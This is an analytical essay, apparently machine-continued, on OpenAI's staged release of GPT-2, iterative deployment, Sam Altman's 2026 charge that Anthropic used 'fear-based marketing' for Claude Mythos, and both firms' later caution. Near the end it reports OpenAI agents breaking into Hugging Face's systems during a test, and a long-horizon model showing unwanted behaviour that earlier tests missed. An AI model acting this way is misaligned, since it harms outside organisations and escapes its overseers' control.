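Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. Lessons from one model may not apply to the next if it has new abilities.

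Mowshowitz objects that AI is improving exponentially, so a developer that refuses to respond "too early" and waits for effects it can observe will inevitably respond too late. Suppose the harm from some misuse doubles every six months and safeguards take a year to build. If a developer starts work when the harm becomes noticeable, the harm will be four times as large by the time the safeguards are ready. A developer that starts early will look foolish for a while, because the harm won't be noticeable yet.

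Mowshowitz thinks this is what happened with GPT-2. Critics demanded the whole model at once, when nobody knew what people would do with it. The answer turned out to be "nothing", but he says the concerns look silly only in hindsight. He fears OpenAI will be slower to act when a model really is dangerous if it concludes from the episode that it was simply being stupid.

His argument justifies some delay under uncertainty, but it doesn't show how much, and without a limit it would justify almost any precaution. He also describes the GPT-2 release as a test that OpenAI could still turn off, which is only partly right. OpenAI could have cancelled the remaining steps, but it no longer controlled the versions it had already published.

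Mowshowitz agrees with iterative deployment for current models, although he considers OpenAI's reasons for it mainly commercial and thinks it "essentially a coincidence" that safety considerations also favor it. He supports it only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop. OpenAI has shown some willingness to stop. It paused some model work in August 2026 over safety concerns, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.

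OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, and it does not appear to have answered Brundage publicly since.

### Which account fits Altman's own statements?

Altman's explanations of GPT-2 fit Brundage's account better than they fit OpenAI's, because none of them depends on AGI arriving in one jump. When he warned about larger models in February 2020, he was forecasting continuous progress. In March 2023 he defended the decision by saying that people needed time to adapt, the reason he had given Loizos two months earlier for releasing AI gradually. He gave Thompson much the same reason in March 2025, the month of the disputed document.

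Altman's remark that OpenAI had been "too conservative" is closer to the company's version. But the remark is about how cautious OpenAI was, and a developer that expects gradual progress can also be too cautious. He immediately qualified it by defending caution under uncertainty, which the document's passage on GPT-2 does not do.

Brundage's account fits OpenAI's method less well. When Altman described gradual release to Loizos, he started with GPT-3 and did not mention GPT-2. The omission may mean little, since she had asked about ChatGPT, but with GPT-3 OpenAI began to learn from a model it could monitor and withdraw. OpenAI took the aim of giving people time and the habit of moving in steps from GPT-2. It gained the control over each model that it now relies on with the API, when, as Altman told Stratechery, it also knew it needed products to sell.

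## Why did Altman accuse Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered Mythos only to selected organisations, which would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. About two weeks later Altman accused the company of "fear-based marketing", much the same charge critics had made against OpenAI over GPT-2.

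### What Altman said

Altman made the accusation on 21 April, when he and Greg Brockman appeared on *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026), an episode of the journalist Ashlee Vance's podcast Core Memory. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he said that some people have long wanted to keep AI "in the hands of a smaller group of people". He granted that some of their reasons were real, because "there are going to be legitimate safety concerns". But he thought fear-based marketing was probably the most effective way for a company to persuade others that it alone could be trusted with AI.

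Altman compared this to a company announcing that it has built a bomb and is about to drop it on people's heads, then offering them a bomb shelter for $100 million, "but only if we pick you as a customer". He called this "incredible marketing". The $100 million was part of the comparison, and Neowin does not report it as a price Anthropic charged.

The news site index.vn quotes Altman as saying that "very dangerous models" would need release "in different ways", but that OpenAI would "err on the side of larger releases". The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter* describes his alternative as iterative deployment, in which OpenAI adds safeguards in stages and gradually gives more people access.

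Altman also had a personal grievance. Somebody had recently attacked his home, and he said on the podcast that he had gone through "a real depressive cycle" afterwards. He added that "the way Anthropic talks about OpenAI does not help". index.vn took this to mean that he partly blamed Anthropic for the attack, though his words don't go that far. OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic for computer security customers, and had launched its own model for them the week before. Altman was therefore not a neutral critic, though he may well have believed what he said about keeping AI in few hands.

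### Why commentators thought of GPT-2

People other than Altman seem to have made the comparison with GPT-2. Neither The AI Corner's long summary nor the news reports quote him mentioning the model, though he could have done so in passing during the almost 90-minute interview.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, made the connection in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* in June, after Anthropic had begun selling a similar model. He noted that several people who wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement had moved to Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark. He wrote that they had been running "literally the same play for seven years", which he summed up as "scare, hype, release".

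Marcus is right that the same people were involved both times, but they could have held the models back out of a lasting belief in caution just as easily as out of a desire for publicity. The phrase "seven years" also makes the pattern sound more regular than it was, since Anthropic sold many models to the public in between without first withholding them.

He also reminded readers that he had told them not to panic, and said the world had not ended. The absence of disaster is weak evidence against the restriction. Anthropic limited access to prevent attacks, so two months without disaster could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the limit worked. OpenAI's search for misuse of GPT-2 had the same weakness.

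### How alike the two cases were

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger at the start | Samples of writing and a list of possible misuses | Security flaws that the model had found in widely used software |
| Who had access first | Everyone to the smallest version, research partners to larger ones | Selected organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase |
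| How long the limit lasted | Almost nine months | About two months, until Anthropic released a similar model with safeguards |
| What the public then got | The full weights | Paid use, with a weaker model handling some requests |
| Commercial benefit | Publicity a month before OpenAI set up its for-profit arm | Publicity, large customers and, according to Marcus, a higher valuation |

Anthropic offered more concrete evidence of danger than OpenAI had, describing things its model had already done rather than what people might do with it. Neowin reported Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. But the site said in April that outsiders could not independently check this.

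If the danger was real, Anthropic could probably only delay it, because other developers, including OpenAI, were also training models for computer security. Jeremy Howard had seen the restriction on GPT-2 as a similar delay.

A short delay is more useful in computer security, though, because a company that learns of a flaw in its software can repair it before attackers get a strong model. Nobody could repair the public's trust in written news in the same way during the nine months of GPT-2's release. OpenAI used that time for research and discussion, which helped less directly.

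This benefit depends on who gets early access. Large companies could protect their own products and the many people who use them, but a small software maker outside the programme gained nothing directly and would face the same attackers later. Altman's complaint about a company picking its customers is therefore partly fair, even if Anthropic chose its partners for good reasons.

The way the restriction ended counts against Altman's larger claim that Anthropic wanted to keep powerful AI in a few hands. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A company with the motive Altman described would hardly have started selling such a model to everyone two months later. Marcus's theory, that Anthropic frightened people to create demand and then met it, fits the June release better.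 So does Anthropic's own explanation, that it was waiting until it had safeguards. Those safeguards, which Marcus dismissed as "some guardrails", are a real difference from GPT-2, which OpenAI finally published with nothing to prevent misuse.

### Was Altman applying a double standard?

Altman had spent years defending OpenAI against the same accusation, most recently by saying that nobody had known whether GPT-2 was safe. Anthropic could say the same about Mythos, and it had described a more concrete danger. If getting publicity doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted to frighten people, it doesn't prove that Anthropic did either.

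Altman said in February 2020 that OpenAI had wanted to give the world a heads-up. That reason also fits Project Glasswing rather well, since Anthropic warned organisations that could act on the warning immediately.

Altman has a reasonable defence, however. In April 2026 he accepted that some models need a restricted release, and objected to frightening language and to a company choosing who gets protection. He had already said that he regretted some of OpenAI's language about GPT-2 and that OpenAI had been too conservative. Someone who thinks he has made a mistake can fairly criticise a competitor for repeating it. OpenAI also gave each version of GPT-2 to everyone for free, while Anthropic gave Mythos to a group of enterprise customers.

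This defence covers Altman's views on how to release a model, which are reasonably consistent, but not what he said about Anthropic's motives. On motives, he gave Anthropic less benefit of the doubt than he had asked for himself. None of his reported remarks includes evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do or restricted the model to gain control. He might reply that Anthropic had not yet shown that it would widen access, but in February 2019 OpenAI had not promised to release a larger GPT-2 either.

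### How OpenAI handled its own models

OpenAI was restricting its own model when Altman spoke. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) reported on 16 April that OpenAI had responded to Mythos with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model trained further to defend computer systems. Individuals had to verify their identity to use it, and companies had to apply through an OpenAI representative. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, also in a limited preview.

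So OpenAI also decided who could use its models for computer security. But people could apply for access, and OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. This was a much larger group than Anthropic's, and it is the best evidence that Altman meant what he said about larger releases.

OpenAI became more cautious over the summer. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Altman said the company had made "many changes" during talks with the Trump administration before releasing GPT-5.6 to the general public. He didn't say what the changes were, so outsiders cannot tell how much they had to do with safety.

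Later that month, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that a model it had built to work on its own for long periods had shown unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed. The company paused internal access, designed new tests and closer monitoring, and then let some staff use the model again. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

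That is a narrower use of the term than Altman's. At Stanford in 2024, he defended iterative deployment as a way for society to adapt alongside the technology. A trial among OpenAI's own employees can teach the company about a model's faults, but the public learns nothing from it until the company publishes an account. In this respect, it is more like the tests OpenAI's partners ran on the larger versions of GPT-2 than like the launch of ChatGPT.

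Altman's public tone changed as well. In early September, shortly before OpenAI released its model Astra, he said in an interview for Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* to "take our word for it" that OpenAI had far more capable models coming soon. The next generation, he said, would be "sobering for everybody". He expected safety work to set the pace of releases from then on. He had reason to worry, because a group of OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test.

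A critic could call this fear-based marketing too. Altman was warning people about models they could not examine, just before a product launch. He had also promised important customers at a preview that Astra would invent new things. A month later, Serazio (2026) made the general point in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning about AI's dangers can also advertise its power. But OpenAI hardly benefited from the Hugging Face break-in, which brought it scrutiny and forced it to explain itself. Altman also tried to avoid sounding alarmist. He told Axios that he didn't want to "go too doomer" and that things had gone "quite well so far", and he called OpenAI "pragmatic centrists".

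Two weeks later, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman went further and said that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can monitor and control it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Miles Brundage had wanted when he criticised OpenAI's 2025 account of GPT-2. However, SiliconANGLE reported that Altman opposed Amodei's call for more regulation because it would mean giving up liberty for safety, although he told Fortune that AI companies needed common standards.

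His view on hacking moved closer to Anthropic's. In October he talked to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, about serious flaws that AI models had found in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. In Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), he predicted "many more serious vulnerabilities than we expect". Collison asked whether it had been a mistake to train models to be good at hacking. Altman accepted that people could fairly ask "who asked for this?", and said that the AI field had not done a great job of explaining why the technology's benefits were worth its risks.

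By November some people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their newest models would ever be safe to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, describes a debate about whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only inside the companies. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, and Altman publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

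Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since a company can cause harm through its own use of a model. Keeping a model internal would also give fewer organisations access to the strongest AI than Project Glasswing did, because Anthropic had at least shared Mythos with others.
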